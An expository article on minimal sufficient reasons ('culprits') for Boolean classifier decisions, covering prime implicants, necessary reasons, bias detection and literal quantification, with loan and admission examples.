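# Minimal sufficient reasons (culprits) behind a Boolean classifier's decision, and the circuits that compute them

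## Boolean classifiers and the logic needed to explain their decisions

A Boolean classifier is a function that takes yes-or-no facts about a case and returns one of two decisions, such as granting or refusing a loan. One exact way to explain such a decision is to give a *culprit*, a minimal set of these facts that is enough to trigger the decision, whatever the other facts are. The theory of culprits rests almost entirely on propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The theory's central notion, the prime implicant, comes from work on simplifying electric circuits in the 1950s.

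A bank's classifier grants a loan to a customer who has never defaulted, owns a home and has a high income, but has no guarantor. Which of these four characteristics triggered the decision? The missing guarantor is unlikely to have helped. Under the rule set out below, no single characteristic is enough, but a clean record together with either a home or a high income is. As a homeowner she would have got the loan even with a low income, and with her high income she would have got it even if she rented.

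### The loan classifier

The rule comes from Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*. It has four *features*, which are variables with two possible values: D (defaulted on an earlier loan), G (has a guarantor), H (owns a home) and I (has a high income). A *characteristic* is one feature with its value. The lower-case letter h stands for "owns a home" and ¬h for "does not own a home"; logicians use the word *literal* for the same thing. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the classifier is the formula

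Δ = (h ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ g) ∧ (¬d ∨ i).

In words, every successful applicant owns a home or has a high income, and one who has defaulted before needs both a guarantor and a high income. The negation describes the applicants whom the bank turns down:

¬Δ = (d ∨ ¬i) ∧ (d ∨ ¬h) ∧ (¬g ∨ ¬i).

An *instance*, written δ, is a set with exactly one characteristic for each feature, so it describes one applicant completely. Four features give 2⁴ = 16 instances, and the classifier accepts eight of them.

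| | no home, no high income | no home, high income | home, no high income | home, high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never defaulted, no guarantor | refuse | grant | grant | grant |
| never defaulted, guarantor | refuse | grant | grant | grant |
| defaulted, no guarantor | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| defaulted, guarantor | refuse | grant | refuse | grant |

The *decision* on δ is positive if δ satisfies Δ and negative if δ satisfies ¬Δ. The customer above is the instance {¬d, ¬g, h, i}, and her decision is positive. If she had defaulted before, her instance would be {d, ¬g, h, i}, and the decision would be negative.

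In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) write Δ_δ for the formula of the class that instance δ received, which is Δ if the decision is positive and ¬Δ if it is negative. This avoids stating everything separately for positive and negative decisions. For example, Δ_δ is Δ for {¬d, ¬g, h, i} and ¬Δ for {d, ¬g, h, i}. Every instance satisfies its own Δ_δ, so explaining a decision always means explaining why δ satisfies Δ_δ.

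### Terms, clauses and prime implicants

A *term* is a set of literals over different variables, joined by "and". The term {¬d, h} stands for ¬d ∧ h and describes everyone who never defaulted and owns a home. An instance is a term that has a literal for every feature. A shorter term describes a larger group of people. A *clause* is a set of literals over different variables joined by "or", such as h ∨ i.

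A formula in *conjunctive normal form* (CNF) is a conjunction of clauses, and both formulas above have that shape. A formula in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF) is a disjunction of terms. The loan classifier has a DNF too:

Δ = (¬d ∧ h) ∨ (¬d ∧ i) ∨ (g ∧ i).

One formula *implies* another if every assignment that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The term {g, i} implies Δ, since every applicant with a guarantor and a high income gets the loan. The term {d, ¬i} implies ¬Δ. The term {d, ¬h} implies neither, because among applicants who defaulted and own no home, those with a guarantor and a high income get the loan and the rest do not.

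*Conditioning* a formula φ on a literal ℓ, written φ|ℓ, means setting ℓ to true and simplifying. Conditioning Δ on d makes ¬d false, which leaves (h ∨ i) ∧ g ∧ i, equivalent to g ∧ i. Conditioning on ¬d satisfies two of the three clauses and leaves h ∨ i. Conditioning also gives a test for implication. Conditioning Δ on g leaves (h ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ i), and conditioning that on i satisfies both remaining clauses, so {g, i} implies Δ.

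An *implicant* of a formula is a term that implies it, and a *prime implicant* is an implicant with no proper subset that is also an implicant. The term {g, h, i} is an implicant of Δ but not a prime one, because {g, i} does the job without h. Drop either literal from {g, i} and some applicants in the larger group fail to get the loan, so {g, i} is prime. The full lists are short:

- Δ has the prime implicants {¬d, h}, {¬d, i} and {g, i}.
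- ¬Δ has the prime implicants {d, ¬g}, {d, ¬i} and {¬h, ¬i}.

The customer with a clean record, a home and a high income has all the characteristics in {¬d, h} and in {¬d, i}, but not those in {g, i}, since she lacks a guarantor. Her loan therefore has two triggers, {¬d, h} and {¬d, i}.

An *implicate* of a formula is a clause that the formula implies, and it is *prime* if no proper subset of it is also an implicate. Δ implies g ∨ h ∨ i, but this clause is not prime because Δ also implies the smaller clause h ∨ i, which is prime. Negating a term gives a clause (the negation of d ∧ ¬g is ¬d ∨ g), so the prime implicates of Δ are the negations of the prime implicants of ¬Δ. In the loan example, they are exactly the three clauses in the formula for Δ. Most CNFs contain clauses that are not prime or omit some prime implicates.

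### Models with numeric weights

Few trained models look like a Boolean formula. Many compute a score from numeric weights and compare it with a threshold. If the inputs are yes-or-no facts, such a model is still a Boolean function, because it assigns one of two decisions to each of finitely many possible instances, and a list of those decisions describes the function completely.

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) works this out for a small naive Bayes classifier of student admissions, which starts from prior odds and multiplies them by one factor for each feature. The features are work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having good grades. The prior probability of admission is 0.30, and the classifier admits anyone whose final probability is at least 0.50. Work experience has a false negative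 rate of 0.04 and a false positive rate of 0.10, so having it multiplies the odds by 0.96/0.10 = 9.6. For a first-time applicant who has work experience and passed the exam but has poor grades, the prior odds of 0.30/0.70 are multiplied by 9.6, 3.5, 2.67 and 0.034. The final odds are about 1.3, a probability of 0.56, so the student is admitted. If the same student fails the exam, the factor of 2.67 becomes 0.71, the probability falls to 0.26, and the student is rejected.

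Repeating the sum for all 16 possible students gives six admissions and ten rejections, and a simple formula describes this pattern. The model admits a student who has work experience and good grades, or a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has at least one of work experience and good grades. The formula omits the weights and doesn't distinguish the student at 0.56 from one at 0.997 who has all four attributes. These omissions don't matter when explaining a decision, but they do when explaining a probability.

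The same reasoning covers any model with discrete inputs and two possible outputs. Darwiche and Marquis cite work that obtains such formulas for Bayesian network classifiers, random forests and some neural networks. Continuous inputs must first be made discrete, as the loan example does by splitting income into "high" and everything else. Listing all instances is infeasible beyond a few dozen features, so practical work relies on compilation, which translates a trained model into a circuit that makes the same decisions.

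### Linear time, polynomial time and NP-hardness

Computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. *Linear time* means that the steps stay below some constant times the input size, so doubling the input at most about doubles the work. Checking whether a term implies a CNF takes linear time, because one pass through the formula is enough to look in each clause for a literal from the term. For example, {¬d, h} implies Δ because h occurs in h ∨ i and ¬d occurs in the other two clauses. *Polynomial time* allows any fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. A table of all instances grows much faster, with 16 rows for four features, 65,536 for sixteen, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

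NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) gives satisfiability (SAT) as the prototype, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean circuit outputs 1 for some input. Checking one input is quick, but finding one that works may require searching through exponentially many. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most theorists expect that none exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and many large inputs that arise in practice are easy.

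A problem can be proved NP-hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. Shih and colleagues prove a result about classifiers this way, starting from number partitioning, which asks whether some given positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number a becomes a feature of a naive Bayes classifier with even prior odds, and the feature's rates are set so that a "yes" adds a to the log-odds and a "no" subtracts it. An instance's final log-odds are then the sum of its "yes" numbers minus the sum of its "no" numbers, which is zero exactly when the instance is an equal split. Flipping every answer flips the sign of the log-odds, so if no equal split exists, exactly half of the instances are positive. If one exists, fewer than half are, because a tie counts as negative. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 (where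 1 + 2 = 3) give three positive instances out of eight, while 1, 2 and 4 give four.

A fast way to count the positive instances of such classifiers would therefore solve number partitioning, so counting them is NP-hard. Translating these classifiers into decision diagrams is also NP-hard, because decision diagrams are a kind of circuit on which counting takes linear time.

### Prime implicants from 1952 to 2018

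Quine (1952), in *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions*, introduced prime implicants to readers of a mathematics journal for an engineering purpose. Claude Shannon had shown in 1938 that formulas of propositional logic correspond to switching circuits, so a shorter formula could mean a cheaper circuit. Quine proved that any simplest DNF of a formula is a disjunction of its prime implicants, and gave a routine for listing them. The routine starts with a list of all the positive instances. Whenever two entries differ only in the sign of one literal, it adds their common part to the list and ticks both. The entries left unticked at the end are the prime implicants. In the loan example, {¬d, g, h, i} and {¬d, ¬g, h, i} yield {¬d, h, i}, which combines with {¬d, h, ¬i} to yield {¬d, h}, which merges no further.

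This method requires writing out every positive instance first. Three years later, Quine (1955), in *A Way to Simplify Truth Functions*, removed that step with an operation on terms called the *consensus*. If one term contains a variable and another contains its negation, their consensus combines everything else in the two terms, as long as no other variable appears in one term and negated in the other. Repeatedly adding consensus terms, and deleting any term that contains a shorter one on the list, leaves all the prime implicants. Suppose the loan rule were written as (¬d ∧ h) ∨ (¬d ∧ i) ∨ (d ∧ g ∧ i). The consensus of ¬d ∧ i and d ∧ g ∧ i is g ∧ i, which makes d ∧ g ∧ i redundant and leaves the three prime implicants ¬d ∧ h, ¬d ∧ i and g ∧ i. Quine added a note crediting the discovery to Edward Samson and Burton Mills, who had described it in a 1954 Air Force memorandum.

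McCluskey (1956), in *Minimization of Boolean Functions*, adapted Quine's earlier routine for digital computers. He replaced the letters with strings of 0, 1 and dashes, so that 0111 and 0011 merge into 0-11, and grouped the strings by how many 1s they contain. Two strings that differ in one digit must be in neighbouring groups, so most comparisons can be skipped. Engineers call the combined procedure the Quine–McCluskey algorithm.

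AI researchers took up the idea in the 1980s, at first for reasoning about hypotheses and faults. Reiter and de Kleer (1987) characterised the simplest explanations of an observation as conjunctions of literals that imply it, given some background knowledge, and contain no smaller conjunction that does. (They use "prime implicant" for what is here a prime implicate.) De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990), in *Characterizing Diagnoses*, then applied prime implicants to broken devices. One of their examples is a chain of two inverters, each of which should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If 0 goes in and 1 comes out, at least one inverter is faulty, so there are three complete diagnoses, in which only the first is faulty, only the second is, or both are. A *kernel diagnosis* leaves out every component whose state makes no difference. The two kernel diagnoses here, "the first is faulty" and "the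 second is faulty", are the prime implicants of "at least one inverter is faulty". De Kleer and colleagues saw that the match with circuit design is exact and that the same difficulties arise. There may be too many prime implicants to list, and picking a smallest set of them that still covers every diagnosis is NP-hard.

Shih and colleagues applied the notion to classifier decisions in 2018. Explaining a decision about one person requires only the prime implicants of Δ_δ whose literals are all characteristics of that person, usually far fewer than the formula's total. In their admissions model, a student who has good grades and work experience but failed the exam and had applied before has one such prime implicant, made up of the grades and the experience. A student with all four positive characteristics has three.

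Darwiche and Hirth point out that an explanation may need prime implicants that circuit design discards as redundant, since an engineer wants only enough of them to reproduce the function. Quine's 1952 paper gives the example of a formula that is true unless p, q and r all have the same value. It has six prime implicants, but three are enough to reproduce the function: p ∧ ¬q, ¬p ∧ r and q ∧ ¬r. For the instance {p, ¬q, ¬r}, a circuit built from these three retains only p ∧ ¬q, although p ∧ ¬r guarantees the same output and is just as short.

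## The definition of a culprit and the theorems that follow from it

A subset γ of an instance δ's characteristics is *sufficient* if it implies Δ_δ, so that every instance containing γ gets the same decision as δ. A *culprit* for the decision on δ is a sufficient subset of δ with no sufficient proper subset.

The loan customer {¬d, ¬g, h, i} has 16 subsets of characteristics. Only the six that include the clean record and at least one of the home and the high income are sufficient. Of these, only the two triggers found earlier, {¬d, h} and {¬d, i}, are minimal, so they are her culprits. Adding a characteristic to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, because the larger set describes a smaller group of people. A sufficient set is therefore minimal if removing any single characteristic makes it insufficient.

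The culprits are exactly the prime implicants of Δ_δ that are subsets of δ. A culprit γ implies Δ_δ, so it is an implicant. It is prime because any smaller implicant inside γ would be a sufficient subset of δ, which contradicts the minimality of γ. Conversely, a prime implicant contained in δ is sufficient and none of its proper subsets is, so it is a culprit.

Darwiche and Marquis also interpret a culprit as a group of people. The set {¬d, h} describes four of the 16 possible applicants, all of whom get the loan, and dropping either characteristic adds someone whom the bank refuses. A culprit is a group that includes the applicant, whose members all get the same decision, and that cannot be widened by dropping a characteristic without adding someone who gets a different one. The remaining features don't affect the decision within the group, but a feature that is irrelevant under one culprit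 can matter under another, as income and home do for the loan customer.

### Four names for one notion

Shih and colleagues introduced the notion in 2018 as the *PI-explanation*, where PI stands for prime implicant. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva called it an *abductive explanation* in 2019, after abduction, the inference from an observation to something that would explain it. Darwiche and Hirth called it a *sufficient reason* in 2020, a name Lindner and Möllney had used a year earlier in work on moral judgments. Darwiche and Marquis call it a *culprit*.

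Shih and colleagues had already used "culprits" informally for the *minimum-cardinality explanation*. For a positive decision, this is a smallest set of the instance's "yes" answers that keeps the decision positive when every other answer is "no". The loan customer has two "yes" answers, her home and her high income, and either one alone is such an explanation. Neither alone is a culprit as defined here, because the decision also depends on her clean record, a "no" answer that the explanation leaves out.

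### Existence and sharing

Every decision has at least one culprit. The whole instance δ is sufficient, since it satisfies Δ_δ. If it is not minimal, we can remove a characteristic and still have a sufficient set. An instance has finitely many characteristics, so repeating this step eventually leaves a culprit. Removing ¬g and then h from the loan customer's instance leaves {¬d, i}, while removing ¬g and then i leaves {¬d, h}. Darwiche and Hirth (2022), in *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions*, argue from prime implicants instead. A formula is equivalent to the disjunction of all its prime implicants, so δ must satisfy a prime implicant of Δ_δ, and any term that δ satisfies is a subset of δ. If a classifier accepts everyone, the only culprit is the empty set.

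Two decisions that share a culprit must be equal. Suppose γ is a culprit for both δ and δ′, and the decisions differ. Then one of Δ_δ and Δ_δ′ is Δ and the other is ¬Δ, so γ implies both Δ and ¬Δ. Only an inconsistent set of literals can imply both, but γ is consistent because it is part of an instance.

The converse fails. The applicants {¬d, ¬g, h, ¬i} and {d, g, ¬h, i} both get the loan, although they have no characteristic in common. The only culprit is {¬d, h} for the first and {g, i} for the second.

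### Minimal and shortest culprits

"Minimal" here means that nothing can go, which is weaker than "shortest". The loan classifier is too small to show the difference, but a classifier for college admission from Darwiche and Hirth does show it. Its five features are E (passed the entrance exam), F (first application), G (good grades), W (work experience) and R (rich hometown). The formula is

Δ = [E ∧ ((F ∧ (G ∨ W)) ∨ (¬F ∧ R))] ∨ (G ∧ R ∧ W).

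First-time applicants who passed the exam also need good grades or work experience, and repeat applicants who passed also need a rich hometown. Applicants who failed the exam need all three. The formula has six prime implicants: {e, f, g}, {e, f, w}, {e, ¬f, r}, {e, g, r}, {e, r, w} and {g, r, w}.

All six have three literals, but rejections can have culprits of different lengths. For example, a first-time applicant from a rich hometown who failed the exam and has poor grades and no work experience, {¬e, f, ¬g, ¬w, r}, is rejected with culprits {¬e, ¬g}, {¬e, ¬w} and {f, ¬g, ¬w}. The last is longer than the others but contains neither of them, and removing any characteristic makes it insufficient. It is also the only one without ¬e, so it alone shows that she would have been rejected even if she had passed the exam.

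A shortest culprit is always minimal, since any sufficient proper subset would be shorter. Short explanations are easier to read, and Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, give algorithms that list only the shortest culprits. This loses the information in longer culprits, such as the rejected applicant's third.

Darwiche and Marquis extend the definition from single applicants to groups whose members all get the same decision. The college rejects all repeat applicants who failed the exam and do not come from a rich hometown. This decision has the culprits {¬e, ¬r} and {¬f, ¬r}.

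### Duality with necessary reasons

A culprit explains why the classifier made a decision. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish this from the "why not" question of how the decision could have been different. A *necessary reason* answers the "why not" question. It is a minimal set S ⊆ δ such that the rest of the instance, δ \ S, is not sufficient.

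Since δ \ S is not sufficient, some change confined to S overturns the decision. That change must alter every characteristic in S, because otherwise the altered ones would form a smaller set with the same property. A Boolean feature has only one other value, so the only such change is to flip everything in S and leave the rest alone. If features can have more than two values, one new value may overturn the decision while another does not. Darwiche and Ji require only that some change overturns it, while Amgoud and Cooper require that every change does.

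Ignatiev and colleagues formalised this notion in 2020 as the *contrastive explanation*. The name "necessary reason" in this sense comes from Darwiche and Ji. (Darwiche and Hirth had used it in 2020 for a culprit that is the only one its decision has.)

The decision to approve the loan customer has two necessary reasons, {¬d} and {h, i}. The bank would refuse her if she had defaulted before, or if she had neither the home nor the high income. It would still approve her if she lacked only the home or only the high income.

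A *hitting set* of a family of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each member. Darwiche and Hirth credit Ignatiev and colleagues with showing that the culprits are the minimal hitting sets of the necessary reasons and vice versa, so each collection determines the other.

The proof rests on the fact that a set γ ⊆ δ is sufficient exactly when it shares an element with every necessary reason.

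- Suppose γ misses a necessary reason S. Then γ lies inside δ \ S, which is not sufficient, so γ is not sufficient either.
- Suppose γ is not sufficient. Then δ \ γ is a set whose removal leaves something insufficient, so it contains a necessary reason, and γ misses that reason.

The culprits are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the necessary reasons. Conversely, δ \ S is insufficient exactly when it contains no culprit, which means that S shares an element with every culprit. The necessary reasons are the minimal such sets S, so they are the minimal hitting sets of the culprits.

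For the loan customer, a set that hits both necessary reasons, {¬d} and {h, i}, must contain ¬d and at least one of h and i, so the minimal such sets are the two culprits, {¬d, h} and {¬d, i}. A set that hits both culprits must contain ¬d or both h and i, so the minimal such sets are the two necessary reasons. The missing guarantor belongs to no culprit, so it belongs to no necessary reason.

A characteristic that belongs to every culprit, as ¬d does here, is a necessary reason on its own. Changing it alone always overturns the decision, but changing other characteristics as well may not. For example, a customer who has defaulted but has a guarantor, {d, g, h, i}, still gets the loan. Her only culprit is {g, i}, which the original customer lacks. In general, every culprit contains some element of each necessary reason, so an instance that changes all the characteristics in a necessary reason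 contains none of the original culprits. It gets either a different decision or the same decision because of different culprits. Darwiche and Ji justify the word "necessary" by this result.

Necessary reasons are often more useful than culprits to people a classifier has turned down. Amgoud and Cooper cite the psychologist Ruth Byrne for the view that people affected by decisions often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome. The bank refuses the applicant {d, ¬g, h, i}, and the only culprit is {d, ¬g}. Her necessary reasons are {d}, the default, and {¬g}, the lack of a guarantor. She cannot undo the default, but she can look for a guarantor.

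### "Because" and "even if"

Darwiche and Hirth use culprits to define two everyday kinds of statement. First, a classifier makes a decision *because* τ if τ is the decision's only culprit. The bank refused customer {d, ¬g, h, i} because she had defaulted and had no guarantor. The decision to lend to {¬d, ¬g, h, i} has two culprits, so it would be wrong to name either one as *the* reason for her loan.

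Let δ′ be the instance δ with some of its characteristics, ρ, flipped. The statement "the decision sticks *even if* the characteristics in ρ were different, *because* τ" holds if τ is a subset of δ and is the only culprit for δ′. For example, the customer would get the loan even if she had a low income, because she has a clean record and a home. Flipping i gives {¬d, ¬g, h, ¬i}, whose only culprit is {¬d, h}.

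The definition need not separately require δ and δ′ to get the same decision, because the set τ is part of both instances and is sufficient for the decision on δ′. Since τ is part of both, it also cannot contain a flipped characteristic.

These statements require a single culprit, so they hold less often than ordinary speech would suggest. The customer would still get the loan if she had a guarantor, but {¬d, g, h, i} has three culprits, {¬d, h}, {¬d, i} and {g, i}, so no single τ can follow "because".

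### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

Some features may be *protected*, meaning that the classifier should not base decisions on them. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision *biased* if changing only the instance's protected features can change the decision. They call a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision, so a biased classifier may make many unbiased decisions.

In the admission example, the protected feature is R, coming from a rich hometown. The college admits Scott, Robin and April, who all passed the exam and have good grades and work experience. Scott has applied before. April is the only one of the three who does not come from a rich hometown.

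| applicant | instance | culprits | biased decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | {e, ¬f, g, w, r} | {e, ¬f, r}, {e, g, r}, {e, r, w}, {g, r, w} | yes |
| Robin | {e, f, g, w, r} | {e, f, g}, {e, f, w}, {g, r, w}, {e, r, w}, {e, g, r} | no |
| April | {e, f, g, w, ¬r} | {e, f, g}, {e, f, w} | no |

A decision is biased if and only if every one of its culprits contains a protected feature. If some culprit contains none, changing only protected features leaves that culprit intact, so the decision stays the same and is unbiased. Conversely, if the decision is unbiased, the instance's unprotected characteristics are sufficient by themselves, so they contain a culprit with no protected feature.

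All four of Scott's culprits contain r, so his admission is biased. If he did not come from a rich hometown, the college would reject him, and the only culprit would be {¬f, ¬r} (he has applied before and does not come from a rich hometown). Robin has two culprits without r, so the college would admit her whether or not her hometown were rich.

The culprits behind a biased decision need not all contain the same protected feature. In another of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college admits applicants who have good grades and either passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is male and from a rich hometown. His culprits are "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich hometown". If sex and hometown are both protected, his admission is biased, but changing either one alone leaves him admitted, so an auditor who varied one protected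 feature at a time would miss the bias.

Applying the test takes either all the culprits or one that contains no protected feature. Checking only the shortest culprits can give the wrong answer. If the exam were the protected feature, both of the shortest culprits of the rejected applicant above would contain it, and her rejection would look biased. It would not be biased, because the longer culprit {f, ¬g, ¬w} does not contain the exam.

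A classifier is biased if and only if some decision has a culprit that contains a protected feature. If the classifier is biased, it makes some biased decision, and all the culprits of that decision contain protected features. For the other direction, suppose γ is a culprit for δ that contains protected characteristics, and let ρ be the set of those characteristics. Since γ is minimal, γ \ ρ is not sufficient, so some instance β contains γ \ ρ and gets the opposite decision. Changing the protected features of β so that it also contains ρ gives an instance that contains all of γ and so gets the same decision as δ. This instance differs from β only in protected features, so the decision on β is biased.

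Robin's admission, though unbiased, therefore proves that the classifier is biased. We can find an example of this bias from her culprit {e, g, r}. Dropping r leaves {e, g}, and the college rejects the repeat applicant {e, ¬f, g, ¬w, ¬r}, who has both e and g. The college would admit the same applicant if they came from a rich hometown.

A protected feature in any culprit proves that the classifier is biased. A biased classifier can still make decisions whose culprits contain no protected feature, as it does for April, so the culprits of a single decision cannot show that the classifier is unbiased.

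### What the definition leaves out

Culprits depend only on the function from instances to decisions, so two classifiers that agree on every instance have the same culprits for every decision, even if one is a Bayesian network and the other a decision tree. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) treats Bayesian networks, decision trees and neural networks alike in this respect. The definition therefore applies widely, but culprits don't explain how a model reached its output or why its training led to that output.

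Culprits describe the classifier's behavior, not causes in the world. The statement that the loan customer would get the loan even with a low income means that the bank would approve the same form with only the income entry changed. A real customer who lost her high income might also fall behind on an earlier loan, and the bank refuses the resulting form, {d, ¬g, h, ¬i}. So the statement is true of the classifier but could be false as a prediction about her. The bias theorems have the same limit. If the college replaced hometown on its form with the name of the applicant's school, no culprit could contain R, but applicants from rich hometowns might fare just as well as before.

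The definition also treats all combinations of the other characteristics equally, however rare they are. Four kinds of loan applicant have both a home and a high income, and the bank lends to three of them. It refuses those who have defaulted and have no guarantor, so {h, i} is not sufficient. Even if only one in a million applicants with a home and a high income were of this kind, {h, i} would still not be a culprit, although it would predict the bank's decision almost perfectly.

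Darwiche gives the example of a neural network that decides whether a 16 × 16 pixel image shows the digit 0 or the digit 1. For one image of a zero, three white pixels out of 256 form a culprit. The network labels any image with those three pixels white as 0, whatever the other 253 pixels look like, and most of these images are random noise that nobody would ever submit. Such images are possible, but with other kinds of features some combinations cannot occur at all, and these impossible combinations have led to changes in the definition of a culprit.

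## Universal quantification over literals and the complete reason

Some decisions have too many culprits to list. Suppose an office accepts any application that includes at least one document from each of 30 pairs, such as a passport or an identity card. An applicant who submits all 60 documents has 2³⁰ culprits, more than a billion, because any choice of one document from each pair is a minimal sufficient set. The formula (x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ … ∧ (x₃₀ ∨ y₃₀) fits on a few lines, and its prime implicants are exactly those culprits.

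Here the classifier's own formula encodes the culprits, but usually Δ_δ also has prime implicants that do not fit the instance. The loan classifier, for example, has the prime implicant {g, i}, which is not a culprit for a customer without a guarantor. Darwiche and Hirth introduced the *complete reason*, a formula whose prime implicants are exactly the culprits. Darwiche and Marquis showed that universally quantifying the instance's characteristics from Δ_δ yields this formula. Their operation refines an older one that quantifies whole variables.

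### Quantifying a variable

Quantifying a variable X universally from a formula φ means requiring φ to hold for both values of X:

∀X·φ = (φ|x) ∧ (φ|¬x).

The result is the weakest formula that implies φ and does not depend on X. George Boole used the operation in 1854 under the name "elimination". From y = xz, for example, he could infer y = yz without knowing x. He wrote the premise as y − xz = 0. Since x is either 0 or 1, either y = 0 or y − z = 0, so the product y(y − z) is 0, which simplifies to y = yz.

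In the loan example, setting I to true reduces Δ to ¬d ∨ g, and setting it to false reduces Δ to h ∧ ¬d. The second formula implies the first, so their conjunction is ∀I·Δ = h ∧ ¬d. The applicants who satisfy it are the ones who get the loan whatever their income. In general, an instance δ satisfies ∀X₁, …, Xₙ·Δ_δ exactly when the decision on δ does not depend on the features X₁, …, Xₙ.

This operation removes too much to be useful for finding culprits. The loan customer {¬d, ¬g, h, i} has a high income (i), and {¬d, i} is one of her culprits, but it is missing from ∀I·Δ = ¬d ∧ h because the operation eliminates i along with ¬i. Quantifying all four features leaves the constant false, as it does for any classifier that makes both positive and negative decisions. An explanation of her loan should be able to use i, which she has, and should avoid only ¬i, which she lacks.

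### Quantifying a literal

For any literal ℓ, a formula φ is equivalent to (ℓ ∨ (φ|¬ℓ)) ∧ (¬ℓ ∨ (φ|ℓ)). If ℓ is true, the second part requires φ|ℓ, and if ℓ is false, the first part requires φ|¬ℓ. Darwiche and Marquis define the universal quantification of ℓ by dropping ¬ℓ from this expression:

∀ℓ·φ = (φ|ℓ) ∧ (ℓ ∨ (φ|¬ℓ)).

The notation is easy to misread, since quantifying ℓ keeps ℓ and eliminates ¬ℓ.

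Take φ = (x ⇔ y), which is true when x and y have the same value. Conditioning on x leaves y, and conditioning on ¬x leaves ¬y. This gives three results:

- ∀x·φ = y ∧ (x ∨ ¬y) = x ∧ y
- ∀¬x·φ = ¬y ∧ (¬x ∨ y) = ¬x ∧ ¬y
- ∀X·φ = y ∧ ¬y = false

Two assignments satisfy φ, one with both variables true and one with both false. Universally quantifying the literal x keeps only the first, and quantifying ¬x keeps only the second. Quantifying the variable X keeps neither, so the result is false. Quantifying x and then ¬x gives the same result. In general, quantifying a variable is equivalent to quantifying both of its literals, so literal quantification is the more basic operation.

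The two operations are also related by the equation ∀ℓ·φ = (ℓ ∧ φ) ∨ (∀X·φ), where X is the variable of ℓ. Quantifying ℓ keeps every assignment that quantifying X keeps, plus every assignment that contains ℓ and satisfies φ. In the loan example, ∀i·Δ is Δ, since nobody gets the loan thanks to a low income. Quantifying ¬i gives ¬d ∧ h, which describes the people who would get the loan even without a high income.

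A formula is *independent* of a literal if it can be written without that literal, using negation only on variables. Darwiche and Marquis prove that ∀ℓ·φ is the weakest formula that implies φ and is independent of ¬ℓ.

### Boundary models

A *model* of a formula is an assignment that satisfies it, so the models of Δ are the positive instances. A model is *ℓ-boundary* if it contains ℓ and stops being a model when we flip ℓ. The loan customer is a ¬d-boundary model of Δ, because the bank would refuse her if she had a default on her record. She is not h-boundary, because she would get the loan even without her home.

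Quantifying ℓ drops exactly the ¬ℓ-boundary models and keeps all the others. This follows from the definition by checking two cases:

- If a model of φ contains ℓ, it satisfies φ|ℓ and also ℓ ∨ (φ|¬ℓ), so it stays.
- If a model of φ contains ¬ℓ, it satisfies φ|¬ℓ, so it stays exactly when it also satisfies φ|ℓ. That happens exactly when flipping ¬ℓ gives another model.

Universally quantifying a literal adds no models, since ∀ℓ·φ implies φ. For example, the bank lends to six kinds of applicant who have never defaulted and two who have. It would refuse four of the six if they had a default on their record, so quantifying d removes those four. The remaining four kinds all have a guarantor and a high income, so ∀d·Δ = g ∧ i.

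Darwiche and Marquis therefore describe universal quantification as *selection*. ∀ℓ·Δ selects the positive instances whose decision does not depend on ¬ℓ, either because they lack ¬ℓ or because they would get the same decision without it.

Boundary models also determine the whole formula, unless it is always true or always false. Suppose we know all the boundary models and, for each, the literals on which it is boundary. Flipping a literal on which a known model is not boundary always gives another model, and repeating this eventually finds every model. Seven of the eight positive loan instances are boundary models. The eighth, {¬d, g, h, i}, differs from the loan customer only in having a guarantor. The customer is not boundary on ¬g, so the eighth instance must be positive too. Boundary models can be a much smaller fraction of all models. For example, the formula x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₙ has 2ⁿ − 1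 models but only n boundary models, each with a single variable true.

### Quantifying several literals

Explaining a decision requires universally quantifying all the instance's characteristics, and checking single flips is not enough. The loan customer is neither h-boundary nor i-boundary, so flipping h or i alone would not change the decision. But {h, i} is one of her necessary reasons, so flipping both would lose her the loan.

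Darwiche and Marquis handle this with a second notion, *α-independence*. Let α be a set of literals contained in a model ω of φ. The model is α-independent if the remaining literals, ω \ α, imply φ, so that changing any of the literals in α, alone or together, gives another model. The loan customer is an {h}-independent and an {i}-independent model of Δ, but not an {h, i}-independent one.

Let ω be an assignment, let ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ be literals, and let α be the set of literals in ω that are negations of ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ. By their theorem, ω satisfies ∀ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ·φ if and only if ω is an α-independent model of φ.

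To see why, write ω[ℓ] for the assignment obtained from ω by making ℓ true, so that ω[ℓ] = ω if ω already contains ℓ. By the result on boundary models, ω satisfies ∀ℓ·φ exactly when ω and ω[ℓ] both satisfy φ. Applying this twice, ω satisfies ∀ℓ₁(∀ℓ₂·φ) exactly when φ holds in ω, in ω[ℓ₁], in ω[ℓ₂] and in the assignment with both changes. With n literals, φ must hold after every combination of the n changes, and these combinations are exactly the ways of flipping some of the literals in α. The order of the literals therefore does not matter, so we can quantify a set of them at once.

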